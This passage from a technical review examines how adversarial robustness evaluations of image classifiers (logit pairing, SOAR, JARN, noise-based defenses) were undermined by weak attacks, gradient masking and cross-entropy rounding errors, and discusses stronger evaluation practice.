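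The ImageNet attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, or 20/255 in total. The allowed cube is 32/255 wide, so a run that started near one face could not reach the opposite one. Kannan and colleagues did warn that they had no proof that the true robustness was close to what they measured, and that someone might develop attacks against their defense.

### A longer attack on ImageNet

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The released evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged, or for up to 1,000 steps. With perturbations of up to 16/255 and random target classes, accuracy was 0.6%,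 and the network predicted the target class for 98.6% of the images. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

These figures don't directly refute the 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said the numbers in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released. The released network's classification loss also used only clean images, and adversarial examples entered training through the pairing penalty, whereas they had mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training.

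Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images, along the sign of the gradient and one random direction, to see why the attack needed so many steps. ALP sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the surface around it "bumpier" than an undefended network's. On nearly all images, PGD took more steps to converge on the ALP network than on the undefended one. With perturbations of up to 16/255, both networks ended with roughly 0% accuracy, so ALP slowed the attack without making the network more robust.

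They also criticized the training attack because it aimed at a chosen wrong class instead of looking for the highest loss in the region. Later experiments partly support this. On Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training on half clean and half perturbed images reached 17.9% robust accuracy with an untargeted training attack and 9.4% with one aimed at the least likely class. With only perturbed images, the untargeted attack led to lower robust accuracy than the targeted one, 12.5% against 16.3%, and clean accuracy fell to 19.6%.

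### Searching over step size, iterations and starts

Those experiments come from *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), which tested all three penalties on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues had not released any CLP or LSQ networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They ran PGD with a grid of step sizes and iteration counts to find good settings, then repeated the attack from many random starts. They counted an image as robust only if every run failed.

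On the scale from 0 to 255, the default MNIST attack takes 40 steps of 2.55 within a radius of 76.5. The strongest took 200 steps of 50 from 10,000 starts. For the other two datasets, at a radius of 16, the default was 10 steps of 2, and the strongest attack took 400 steps of 4 from 100 starts. All the default attacks used a single start. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images. "Mixed" means adversarial training on half clean and half perturbed images, and "full" means perturbed images only:

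| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest | Tiny-ImageNet, default | Tiny-ImageNet, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| CLP | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| LSQ | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| ALP, clean images | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
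| Mixed | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Mixed and ALP | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Full | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Full and ALP | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

CLP and LSQ lost almost all of their apparent robustness on every dataset. Mosbach and colleagues also attacked a Tiny-ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had trained with ALP on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% under the default attack to 10.0% with more and larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 starts.

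Only ALP combined with adversarial training kept a substantial part of its robustness, and most of that seems to come from the adversarial training. Adding ALP to mixed training raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7, 3.2 and 4.1 points on the three datasets. Adding it to full adversarial training lowered robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

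The gains over mixed training are also uncertain. With 1,000 images and one network for each method, the MNIST difference could easily be due to chance. The CIFAR-10 baselines are weak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's larger network, trained with PGD-10 at the same radius, kept 33% accuracy under a 50-step attack with 10 restarts. Mosbach and colleagues say it is unclear whether ALP's remaining advantage comes from real robustness or only from a more distorted loss surface.

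### How many local maxima trap an attack

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through each image spanned by two random directions. The CLP network's loss surface had many local maxima around MNIST images, and the LSQ network's did around some CIFAR-10 images. PGD with small steps can stop at a maximum where the loss is too low for a misclassification, as gradient ascent does at the centre of the toy loss, but these surfaces have many such maxima.

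Larger steps help because the attack can jump across a dip instead of turning back at its edge. On MNIST, the best step was about two thirds of the radius. More iterations let the attack search more of the region and continue climbing once it finds a better slope. Even with a single start, these changes together reduced the CLP network's accuracy from 62.4% to 29.1%.

The other 25 points came from restarts. For individual images, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 PGD runs and marked a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. At this loss the correct class has a probability of 0.1, so at least one of the nine other classes has a probability at least as high. On some images only a small share of the runs reached this loss. If one start in a thousand succeeds, 100 starts have about a 10% chance of finding an adversarial example, while 10,000 starts are almost certain to find one.

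This differs sharply from the networks Mądry and colleagues examined, where the runs also ended at many separate maxima but reached similar losses. Local maxima therefore don't harm an evaluation if they are all about equally high. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) gives an idea of how restarts affect the measured accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Mosbach found that 1,000 starts of a 100-step attack left 52.9% accuracy on a subset of the test images, compared with 57.2% on the full test set for one start.

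The plots alone can't show whether a network is robust. On MNIST, the network trained with ALP on clean images had a local maximum at the image, which would stop an attack that started there. But the network still kept 88.9% accuracy against an attack with 10,000 random starts.

It is also unclear why CLP and LSQ distort the surface. Unlike single-step adversarial training, they don't use an attack during training that the network could learn to resist. The Gaussian noise may contribute, since Kannan and colleagues found that noise alone raised accuracy under their MNIST attack from nearly 0% to about 25%.

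Estimating the gradient from the network's outputs, as SPSA does, was not enough to get past the maxima. Run from one start, SPSA left the MNIST networks with 44.8% accuracy for CLP and 54.1% for LSQ. Both accuracies were lower than under default PGD, which is a warning sign of gradient masking, but still more than ten times those under the strongest PGD attack.

Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did much better. With a single run of at most 20,000 queries per image, Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced accuracy on the MNIST networks to 6.1% for CLP and 2.6% for LSQ. The strongest PGD attack could need up to two million gradient computations per image. But on CIFAR-10, Square Attack reduced LSQ's accuracy to 7.2%, while PGD with 100 starts reduced it to 1.7%, so neither attack was always better. Following gradients did lead to adversarial examples on these networks, but the original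 evaluations hadn't run PGD well enough to find them.

### What changed afterwards

Logit pairing in its original form is now mostly of historical interest. Later work also cast doubt on its comparison with adversarial training on ImageNet. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-152 against a 30-step attack and tested it at the same radius with random targets. The network kept 52.5% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 39.2% under 2,000 steps. The network and training setup differed from those of Kannan and colleagues, but the result suggests that the 3.9% reported there for adversarial training came from a poor implementation rather than a limit of the method.

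*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) revived logit squeezing as a possible replacement for adversarial training. It tested for gradient masking by repeating PGD from random starts, and accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network levelled off after nine starts. This is some evidence against masking, but nine starts would rarely break an image on which only one start in a thousand succeeds.

Failures like this one led to stricter evaluation standards. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) cited both logit-pairing evaluations and warned that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough. They recommended testing different step sizes, checking that doubling the iterations doesn't make the attack more successful, and trying a gradient-free attack. They also noted that earlier work had found at least 10 random starts effective.

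AutoAttack later automated part of this with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. Croce and Hein cite Mosbach and colleagues' results as evidence that PGD depends heavily on its step size. APGD did worse than PGD with a fixed step mainly on networks with masked gradients, where keeping the step at 2ε throughout worked best.

TRADES, a close relative of ALP, is still widely used. It compares probabilities instead of logits, and its training attack maximizes the same difference that its penalty reduces. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and found that some runs masked their gradients while others with identical settings did not. One run without masking had 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. A masked run had 28.7% under PGD-10 and 10.4% under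 AutoAttack, with a much more rugged loss surface. Choosing between the two by PGD-10 accuracy would have selected the less robust network.

Masking was more common when the penalty on output differences was weaker. With a batch size of 256, it appeared in all 10 runs at a penalty weight of 1, in 7 of 10 at a weight of 3 and in none at a weight of 6. Li and colleagues often reversed it during training by adding Gaussian noise to ten batches of images whenever the attack stopped converging. This raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in the normal runs.

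## SOAR: high accuracy against PGD, low accuracy against AutoAttack

More steps and random starts broke most of the logit-pairing networks, but not networks trained with SOAR (second-order adversarial regularizer), a penalty that Ma and colleagues derived from the full quadratic approximation of the loss. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a small SOAR-trained network kept 56.06% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 54.69% under 1,000-step PGD, but only 18.25% under a version of PGD that maximized a different loss function.

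### From a quadratic approximation to a penalty

SOAR, like adversarial training, aims to lower the highest loss in the allowed region. Ma and colleagues bound that loss with a formula instead of searching for it with an attack. If the loss were exactly linear around x, its highest value in the ℓ∞ cube would be ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁. The term ε‖g‖₁ is their first-order penalty, FOAR.

With the curvature term included, finding the maximum of gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ over a cube is NP-hard. SOAR replaces it with an upper bound:

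1. Replace the cube with the smallest ball that contains it. In d dimensions the ball's radius is √d · ε, or about 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.
2. Combine slope and curvature in one matrix. Let M be the Hessian with g added as an extra row and column and a 1 in the corner, and let δ′ be δ with a 1 appended. Then gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ = ½δ′ᵀMδ′ − ½.
3. Bound δ′ᵀMδ′ by the squared length of δ′, which is at most dε² + 1, times the largest absolute eigenvalue of M. The Frobenius norm of M is at least as large as that eigenvalue, so it can take the eigenvalue's place.
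4. Estimate the Frobenius norm by the average length of Mz, where z is a random vector with standard normal entries.

Under the quadratic approximation, the paper's Proposition 1 then states that

highest loss ≤ ℓ(x) + ½(dε² + 1) · E‖Mz‖ − ½

where E is the average over z. The last step contains a small mistake. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the average of ‖Mz‖², and the average of ‖Mz‖ can be about 20% smaller. For the one-dimensional loss δ + ½δ² with ε = 1, the stated bound is 1.10, but the loss reaches 1.5. This hardly matters for training, where a constant factor only changes the strength of the penalty. The bound couldn't certify an image anyway. Even for a perfectly flat loss it lies more than 1 above ℓ(x), and the threshold for a guaranteed correct answer is 0.69.

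Replacing the cube with a ball also makes the bound loose. Ma and colleagues ran PGD in both regions at the end of training and reached a loss of 7.0 in the cube and 20.15 in the ball.

SOAR uses one random z per image and approximates the Hessian part of Mz with a finite difference of gradients, using a step of length 0.01, compared with 1.5 in CURE. If both use pixel values from 0 to 1, SOAR measures curvature over a distance 150 times shorter, so it can miss kinks that an attacker would reach.

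SOAR was also hard to train. Ma and colleagues had to start from an ordinary trained network, cap the penalty, and remove the batch-normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal signals. Very deep networks are hard to train without those layers, so the main results come from a ResNet-10. On a WideResNet, an epoch of SOAR took 26.5 minutes, compared with 19 for adversarial training with PGD-10.

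### How the penalty vanishes on a confident network

Logistic regression shows what can go wrong. Let s be the score in favour of the correct class, w the vector of weights, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) the probability of the correct class. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)w and the Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ. Over a ball of radius R, the quadratic approximation can rise by at most

(1 − p)R‖w‖ + ½p(1 − p)R²‖w‖²

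Both terms contain the factor 1 − p, so both approach zero as the network becomes certain. Suppose the score is 10, the weights have length 10 and R is 1.74. The estimated rise in loss is then only 0.008. But a perturbation of length 1.74 can lower the score by 17.4, to −7.4, where the loss is 7.4. Doubling the weights doubles this worst-case loss to 14.8 but divides the estimated rise by almost 6,000. Training can therefore lower both the clean loss and the penalty by making the weights larger, while the same inputs remain adversarial examples.

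To fix this, Ma and colleagues compute the penalty at a point where the model is less confident. They start at a random point within ε/2 of the image, take one gradient-sign step of ε/2, and clip the result to the cube of radius ε/2 around the image. They evaluate both the classification loss and the penalty there, and replace ε with ε/2 in the penalty.

In the logistic example, moving half of the 1.74 lowers the score to 1.3. The quadratic approximation from there gives a worst loss of 8.4, close to the true 7.4. The remedy fails when the weights are ten times as large, because the score at the halfway point is still 13 and the penalty is again about 0.008, while the worst loss is 74.

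The experiments fit this analysis. Ma and colleagues trained networks with the penalty computed at three different points. They then attacked each network with PGD-20, and also with PGD-20 examples made for an ordinary ResNet-10. Confidence here is the average probability of the predicted class on clean test images:

| Where training computes the penalty | Confidence | PGD-20 | Transferred examples |
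|---|---|---|---|
| At the image | 99.99% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| At a random nearby point | 99.98% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
| At a one-step adversarial point | 97.71% | 56.06% | 79.25% |

The first two networks have severe gradient masking. They misclassified almost every adversarial example made for another network, while their own gradients were nearly useless for PGD. When training computed the penalty at the image, an average of only 1,043 of the gradient's 3,072 entries were nonzero, compared with 3,069 when it used the one-step point.

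Even with the remedy, the network's confidence was far higher than the 70.33% average of an adversarially trained network. It was 97.94% on one-step adversarial images, so by the end of training it was no longer low at the halfway point. But high average confidence alone doesn't protect a network from PGD. An ordinary ResNet-10 averaged 98.11% confidence, and its accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.14%.

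The remedy also turns part of SOAR into single-step adversarial training at 4/255, a radius where that method usually works. Ma and colleagues don't report results for this part alone, so it is unclear how much the second-order penalty contributes. They saw large drops in accuracy in long runs, which they compare to catastrophic overfitting and avoided by tuning the learning rate.

### The same networks under different attacks

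The following accuracies are for ResNet-10 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three training runs. The last four attacks are the parts of AutoAttack:

| Attack | Adversarial training | FOAR | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.64% | 65.84% | 87.95% |
| PGD-20 | 42.86% | 32.28% | 56.06% |
| PGD-1000 | 42.17% | 31.89% | 54.69% |
| PGD-20, 50 restarts | 42.55% | 32.08% | 54.20% |
| SimBA | 47.27% | 35.97% | 68.57% |
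| APGD, cross-entropy | 41.57% | 31.15% | 53.40% |
| APGD, logit-difference ratio | 38.99% | 27.56% | 18.25% |
| FAB | 39.68% | 27.92% | 20.22% |
| Square Attack | 47.84% | 35.92% | 35.94% |

SOAR appeared robust under the usual checks. Running PGD for fifty times as many steps lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points, and using 50 restarts lowered it by 1.9. SimBA and transferred examples, which can expose gradient masking, were both weaker than PGD. Accuracy was still 53.40% under APGD, which adapts its step size, when the attack maximized the cross-entropy. Switching APGD to the ratio loss lowered SOAR's accuracy by another 35 points, but lowered the adversarially trained network's by only 2.6.

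The choice of loss also reverses the ranking of SOAR and adversarial training. SOAR's accuracy is 13 points higher under PGD-20 but 21 points lower under the ratio loss. Relative to FOAR, SOAR's second-order penalty raised accuracy by 24 points under PGD-20 but lowered it by 9 points under the ratio loss.

Some of the 35 points may come from targeting, because AutoAttack uses the ratio loss to target nine wrong classes in turn but uses the cross-entropy without a target. Croce and Hein measured the effects of the loss and of targeting separately on a network from another defense, which trains on examples that disturb the network's internal features. APGD reduced that network's accuracy to 64.42% with the cross-entropy, 48.96% with the untargeted ratio loss and 37.29% with the targeted ratio loss. Ma and colleagues report only the targeted version for SOAR. But targeting can't be the whole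 explanation, because Square Attack is also untargeted and it reduced SOAR's accuracy to 17 points below what APGD left with the cross-entropy.

SOAR's accuracy deficit relative to adversarial training shrinks at smaller radii. Under the ratio loss, SOAR had 33.22% accuracy at 6/255 and 52.64% at 4/255, while adversarial training had 49.65% and 60.11%. In the ℓ2 norm at a radius of 1.74, the size of the ball in the derivation, SOAR had 51.37% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0.97% with the ratio loss. An adversarially trained network had 24.61% and 22.00%, respectively.

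### What Ma and colleagues make of the result

Ma and colleagues offer three hypotheses for SOAR's low accuracy against AutoAttack. SOAR may overfit to adversarial examples made with cross-entropy loss, it may rely partly on gradient masking, or its second-order approximation may still be too inaccurate at the full radius. In *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) also suspect overfitting to one loss function.

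Overfitting to the cross-entropy is hard to distinguish from gradient masking here, because whether a network misclassifies a perturbed image does not depend on the loss used to find that image. PGD, following the cross-entropy gradient, missed adversarial examples that APGD with the ratio loss found in the same cube. This is gradient masking, but specific to one loss. The gradients of the scores were still useful, since the two most effective attacks, APGD with the ratio loss and FAB, both follow them. SOAR computes its penalty from the cross-entropy alone, so it is plausible that training shaped the cross-entropy surface in particular, much as masking can lower some penalties used in single-step training.

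The numbers support the approximation hypothesis less clearly. A quadratic fitted at one point may not bound the real loss at all, as in the logistic example. Ma and colleagues instead describe the problem as a loose upper bound, but even a loose bound would protect the network if training made the bound small enough. They cite the better results at 4/255, but accuracy under any two attacks must converge as the radius approaches zero. The single-step training at 4/255 might also account for much of the accuracy there.

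They also argue that SOAR is not a failed defense, because a gradient-free attack should reduce a network to 0% accuracy if masking is its only protection, and SOAR stayed well above 0% under SimBA and Square Attack. Its 68.57% accuracy under SimBA is poor evidence, since other attacks broke most of those images. Its 18.25% accuracy under the ratio loss is better evidence, since an ordinary network keeps almost none. Some of SOAR's robustness at 8/255 is therefore probably real, but it is at most 18.25%, less than half of what adversarial training reached under the same attack. In the ℓ2 test at 1.74, SOAR had almost no accuracy left.

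### Rounding errors in the cross-entropy gradient

The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

∇ℓ = Σ pᵢ∇(zᵢ − z_y)

Here zᵢ and pᵢ are the score and probability of wrong class i, and z_y is the score of the correct class. With only two classes, this gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the score difference. In exact arithmetic, an attack that uses only the gradient's signs would then take the same steps with either loss. Changing the loss can therefore help such an attack by avoiding rounding errors or by weighting the wrong classes differently.

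Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) study the rounding errors in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. Suppose the correct class's score leads by 20, so that its probability p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ below 1. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so p rounds to exactly 1. If the software computes 1 − p by subtraction, the term that would lower the correct class's score disappears while the small terms that raise the other scores remain, so the gradient is nonzero but wrong. Once a class trails by more than about 103 (about 17 in half precision), its probability also rounds to zero. If every wrong class trails by that much, the whole gradient vanishes.

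Their remedy divides all the scores by the current lead and multiplies them by a factor t before computing the cross-entropy. An earlier version fixed t at 1. The new version recomputes t at every step to minimize the worst-case relative error. For two classes and a correctly classified image, the best t is about 1.28, but it makes the useful part of the gradient less than 4% larger than t = 1 does, so the theory predicts only a small gain.

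The clearest demonstration uses neural level sets, the CIFAR-10 defense whose scores Croce and Hein had rescaled. After 100 steps of PGD, accuracy was 79.12% with the cross-entropy loss and 40.12% with the rescaled loss, close to the 39.77% under AutoAttack. Fixing t at 1 gave 40.15%, and the plain difference between the best wrong score and the correct one gave 40.07%. The exact choice of t therefore hardly mattered, as long as the loss avoided extreme probabilities.

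Yu and colleagues go further and attribute the cross-entropy's weakness to rounding on all the networks they tested. This is doubtful, because rescaling also changes how much each wrong class counts. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the two closest wrong classes score 4.9 and 4. The closer wrong class normally gets about 2.5 times the weight of the other. Dividing the scores by the correct class's lead of 0.1 raises this ratio to about 8,000, so the attack concentrates on the easiest target. That could explain gains of two or three points on adversarially trained networks, which are rarely confident enough for rounding to matter. Rescaling also doesn't always close the gap with AutoAttack. On a network trained to enlarge the distance to its decision boundary, accuracy was 47.05% under the rescaled attack and 39.76% under AutoAttack.

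Rounding clearly affected the SOAR networks trained with the penalty at the image itself, where two thirds of the gradient entries were zero. Whether it affected the final version is less certain. With 3,069 nonzero entries, that version's gradient had not vanished on most images, but it could still have been missing one term. Attacking SOAR with rescaled scores would help to settle this, but Ma and colleagues report no such test.

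### Other networks with gradient or smoothness penalties

Attacks using the cross-entropy failed even more badly on some networks trained without a curvature penalty. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with a replacement for the cross-entropy. Its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with the cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with the ratio loss. Across all their deterministic models, APGD with the cross-entropy left accuracy up to 89 percentage points higher than the best single attack did. With the ratio loss, the gap was at most 12 points.

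Their results also include Jacobian adversarially regularized networks (JARN), from *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019). Adversarially trained networks have input gradients that look somewhat like the image itself, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Chan and colleagues asked whether training a network to have image-like gradients would also make it robust. During training, the classifier's gradients pass through a small conversion layer, a second network tries to distinguish the output from real images, and the classifier learns to fool that network.

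The theory behind the penalty is weak. It uses a linear approximation to estimate an upper bound on robustness, and this bound rises as the gradient and the image become more aligned. A higher upper bound allows more robustness but doesn't guarantee it. The penalty also doesn't limit how steep the loss is or how sharply it curves.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, JARN had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 98.1% under both 5 and 40 steps of PGD. The best network in the MNIST table of *AutoAttack*, the page accompanying Croce and Hein's (2020) code, has 96.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, but they didn't test JARN on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the JARN paper reported 15.5% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network that Croce and Hein retrained with the released code to 0.26%.

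JARN failed differently from SOAR. APGD with the cross-entropy loss alone reduced JARN's accuracy to 2.06%, so its gradients were useful for finding adversarial examples and the original attacks had been too weak. FAB left accuracy at 58.13%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it at 71.43%, so anyone who had relied on that attack to check for gradient masking would have thought the network robust.

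The same table lists a network with a much larger gap between claimed and measured robust accuracy, from the first version of *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (Jin and Rinard, 2020). Its clean accuracy is 90.84%. Its claimed robust accuracy was 71.22%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.35%.

Jin and Rinard's method, as the later version describes it, picks a random pair of opposite corners of the cube around each image. It penalizes differences between the two corners in the network's outputs and in which ReLUs are on. If the same ReLUs are on throughout the region, the network is linear there. Jin and Rinard argue that checking a set of points is enough if the shape those points span covers the region with high probability. But two opposite corners span only a line through the image, and the cube has 2³⁰⁷² corners. As with other penalties that use random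 directions, training could smooth the surface along most such lines and leave it steep in the few directions an attacker would choose.

The later version reports a much lower accuracy of 40% at 8/255 under a PGD attack adapted to the defense. It also reports a verified accuracy of 21%, meaning that 21% of the test images are classified correctly and provably remain so under every allowed perturbation. Unlike every other robust accuracy here, that figure is a lower bound, so no better attack can reduce it.

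## Testing whether a gradient attack was misled

Verified accuracies are rare for large networks, so an evaluator usually has to judge from an attack's behaviour whether its failures mean anything. The best-known aid is a list of five warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) sets them out as follows:

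- One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use the network's weights, do better than attacks that do.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger perturbation radius doesn't make the attack more successful.

An attack that always found the worst point in the region could not produce any of these results. An iterative attack can always keep the one-step answer, and a larger region contains every point of a smaller one. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so accuracy must fall to zero. Any one of these results therefore proves that the attack missed adversarial examples. An attack that produces none of them can still be far from the worst case, because a weak attack can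 also improve with more steps and a larger radius.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case of masking, but Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that used it as a checklist to rule out masking. Others use only part of the list. For example, *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness* (2019) covers two of the five signs, reporting that attacks on its CIFAR-10 defense succeeded more often as the radius grew and that unbounded attacks always succeeded.

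The result can also depend on which attacks the evaluator picks. On SOAR networks, the black-box Square Attack was stronger than PGD, but SimBA, another black-box attack, was weaker. An evaluator who ran only SimBA would have found no warning sign.

### A noisy defense that passes the checklist

Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights every time it runs, and learns during adversarial training how much noise to use. Its developers reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise. At ε = 4/255, accuracy under PGD with 10 steps and 5 restarts was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it.

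Because the noise changes on every run, each gradient is the slope of a slightly different network. An attacker can compute several gradients at the same point and average them before each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EoT). If the errors in the gradients are independent, averaging 25 gradients reduces the error to a fifth. With 25 gradients per step, PGD left 44.50% accuracy on the noisy network, six points less than on the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in a vision transformer trained on all 1,000 classes, where accuracy under attack was 27.24% without noise, 31.07% with noise, and 25.90% with noise and averaged gradients.

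The checklist did not detect this because the noise weakened the attack without disabling it. A noisy gradient still points toward higher loss on average, so more steps and larger radii still help. Popovic and colleagues found that PGD was stronger than FGSM on the noisy network, as it should be. They rely on the developers' report for the other four signs. The noise may also have weakened the single-step attack used in training, since the noisy network was four points more accurate on clean images and less robust.

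Averaging helps only if the attacker uses enough gradients. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) defend a fixed classifier by first passing each image through one of four small learned filters, picked at random. They train the filters' gradients to point in different directions, so that averaging them gives an attacker a weak signal. On a vision transformer at 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 57.62% with 5 gradients per step, 44.39% with 10 and 38.57% with 20. The main results use 5, so they overstate robustness in this setting by at least 19 points, and accuracy was still falling at 20. With only four filters, an attacker who has the weights could compute the gradient through each one and get the exact average.

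### When any pixel can take any value

The unbounded attack is the clearest of the five tests because the right answer is known in advance. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, used it on networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. They were studying whether a dishonest printer could add a faint pattern that makes a blank bubble count as a vote. The networks sorted 40 × 50 pixel greyscale images into two classes and had no defense.

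These are the accuracies of a ResNet-20 whose training data included ambiguous marks. At a radius of 255/255, the attacker can turn any blank bubble into a filled one:

| Radius | FGSM | PGD | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 72.1% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 75.1% | 16.6% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 66.8% | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 48.0% | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

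The first three attacks maximized the cross-entropy, and all of them failed the unbounded test. APGD even got weaker as the region grew.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to the same kind of rounding error that affects the cross-entropy gradient on other very confident networks. On one image, the two class scores were 49.2 and −48.6, and the gradient rounded to exactly zero. A similar-looking mark with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 had a usable gradient. In a separate sample of 1,000 unambiguous bubbles, 179 (17.9%) had a zero gradient at the first PGD step. That is close to the 16.6% that PGD failed to break at any radius, so PGD probably never moved on most of those images.

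Changing the loss fixed the attack. AutoAttack's ratio loss uses the third-highest score, which doesn't exist with two classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, the difference between the two scores. APGD with this loss succeeded on every image at 4/255. At 255/255, it reduced accuracy to 0% on all six types of network they tested, with either training set.

Their other networks show that the unbounded test can mislead in both directions. PGD and APGD failed completely at 255/255 on a ResNet-20 trained only on unambiguous marks, leaving its accuracy at 100%. But the repaired attack also left accuracy at 100% at 8/255 and 99.5% at 16/255, so the original attacks had given about the right accuracy at small radii.

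The opposite happened with a vision transformer called Twins. APGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 0% at every radius from 8/255 up, so it passed the unbounded test easily. But at 4/255 it left accuracy at 24.3%, while the repaired attack reduced it to 1.1%. A large region contains many adversarial examples, so a poor attack can find some there even if it misses most of the few in a small region.

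On the ResNet-20 trained on unambiguous marks, FGSM reduced accuracy to 0% at 255/255 while the iterative attacks left it at 100%. This is an extreme case of the first warning sign, but FGSM's success is hard to explain. All 1,000 images in the gradient check on this network had a zero gradient at the first step, which would stop FGSM as well as the iterative attacks. The FGSM attack and the gradient check may have computed the gradient differently.

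### Pictures of the loss surface

Many papers offer a plot of the loss as evidence that a defense doesn't mask its gradients. Guesmi and Shafique plotted the loss for the defense DRIFT around an image along two random, perpendicular directions, averaging over 128 random choices of filter at each point. The surface was smooth and almost flat, with a total variation of 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁵. They concluded that DRIFT doesn't rely on masking.

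The plot covers too small an area to support this. Each direction is a vector of length 1, and the plot extends 3/255 either way along it, so even the corners are 0.017 from the image. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, and changing all of them by 4/255 moves the image a distance of 6.1. The plot therefore extends less than 0.3% as far as the attack can go.

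Almost any loss would look flat at this scale. Guesmi and Shafique report a median gradient length of 1.67. In so many dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically 1/388 of the gradient's length, or about 0.0043. Over the width of the plot, this slope changes the loss by about 10⁻⁴, which is roughly what they saw. Under the same linear approximation, an attack that could use this gradient in every pixel at once could raise the loss by up to 10.

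A network whose gradients had vanished would produce a similar but flatter plot. Around a ballot image with a zero gradient, the plotted cross-entropy would be completely flat even if the image were easy to attack. A nearly flat plot is therefore ambiguous even at the right scale. Enlarging it would not resolve the ambiguity, because it would still show only two directions out of 150,528. Using the attack's direction as one axis is better than using two random directions, but if the attack was misled, the plot still leaves out the direction that matters.

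Jagged surfaces are also hard to interpret. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compression model, CRDR, has a setting for realism, or how closely its reconstructions resemble natural photographs. The plotted loss had a standard deviation of 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with low-realism CRDR and 0.32 with high-realism CRDR, and both CRDR surfaces were visibly spiky. High realism gave higher robust accuracy without a spikier surface, so they concluded that gradient masking did not explain the improvement.

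The standard deviation is a poor measure of spikiness because it is also large for a smooth, steep slope. The spikes also didn't stop gradient attacks from working. Attacks that used CRDR's own gradients were the strongest or close to it at 4/255 and 8/255, but they needed many steps. At 4/255, going from 10 steps to 400 lowered accuracy from 36.10% to 19.22% with high realism and from 16.24% to 7.68% with low realism. Accuracy was still higher with high realism, but most of the paper's comparisons use 10 steps. All but one of its attacks also maximized the cross-entropy, so they could have missed masking specific to that loss, as PGD did on SOAR.

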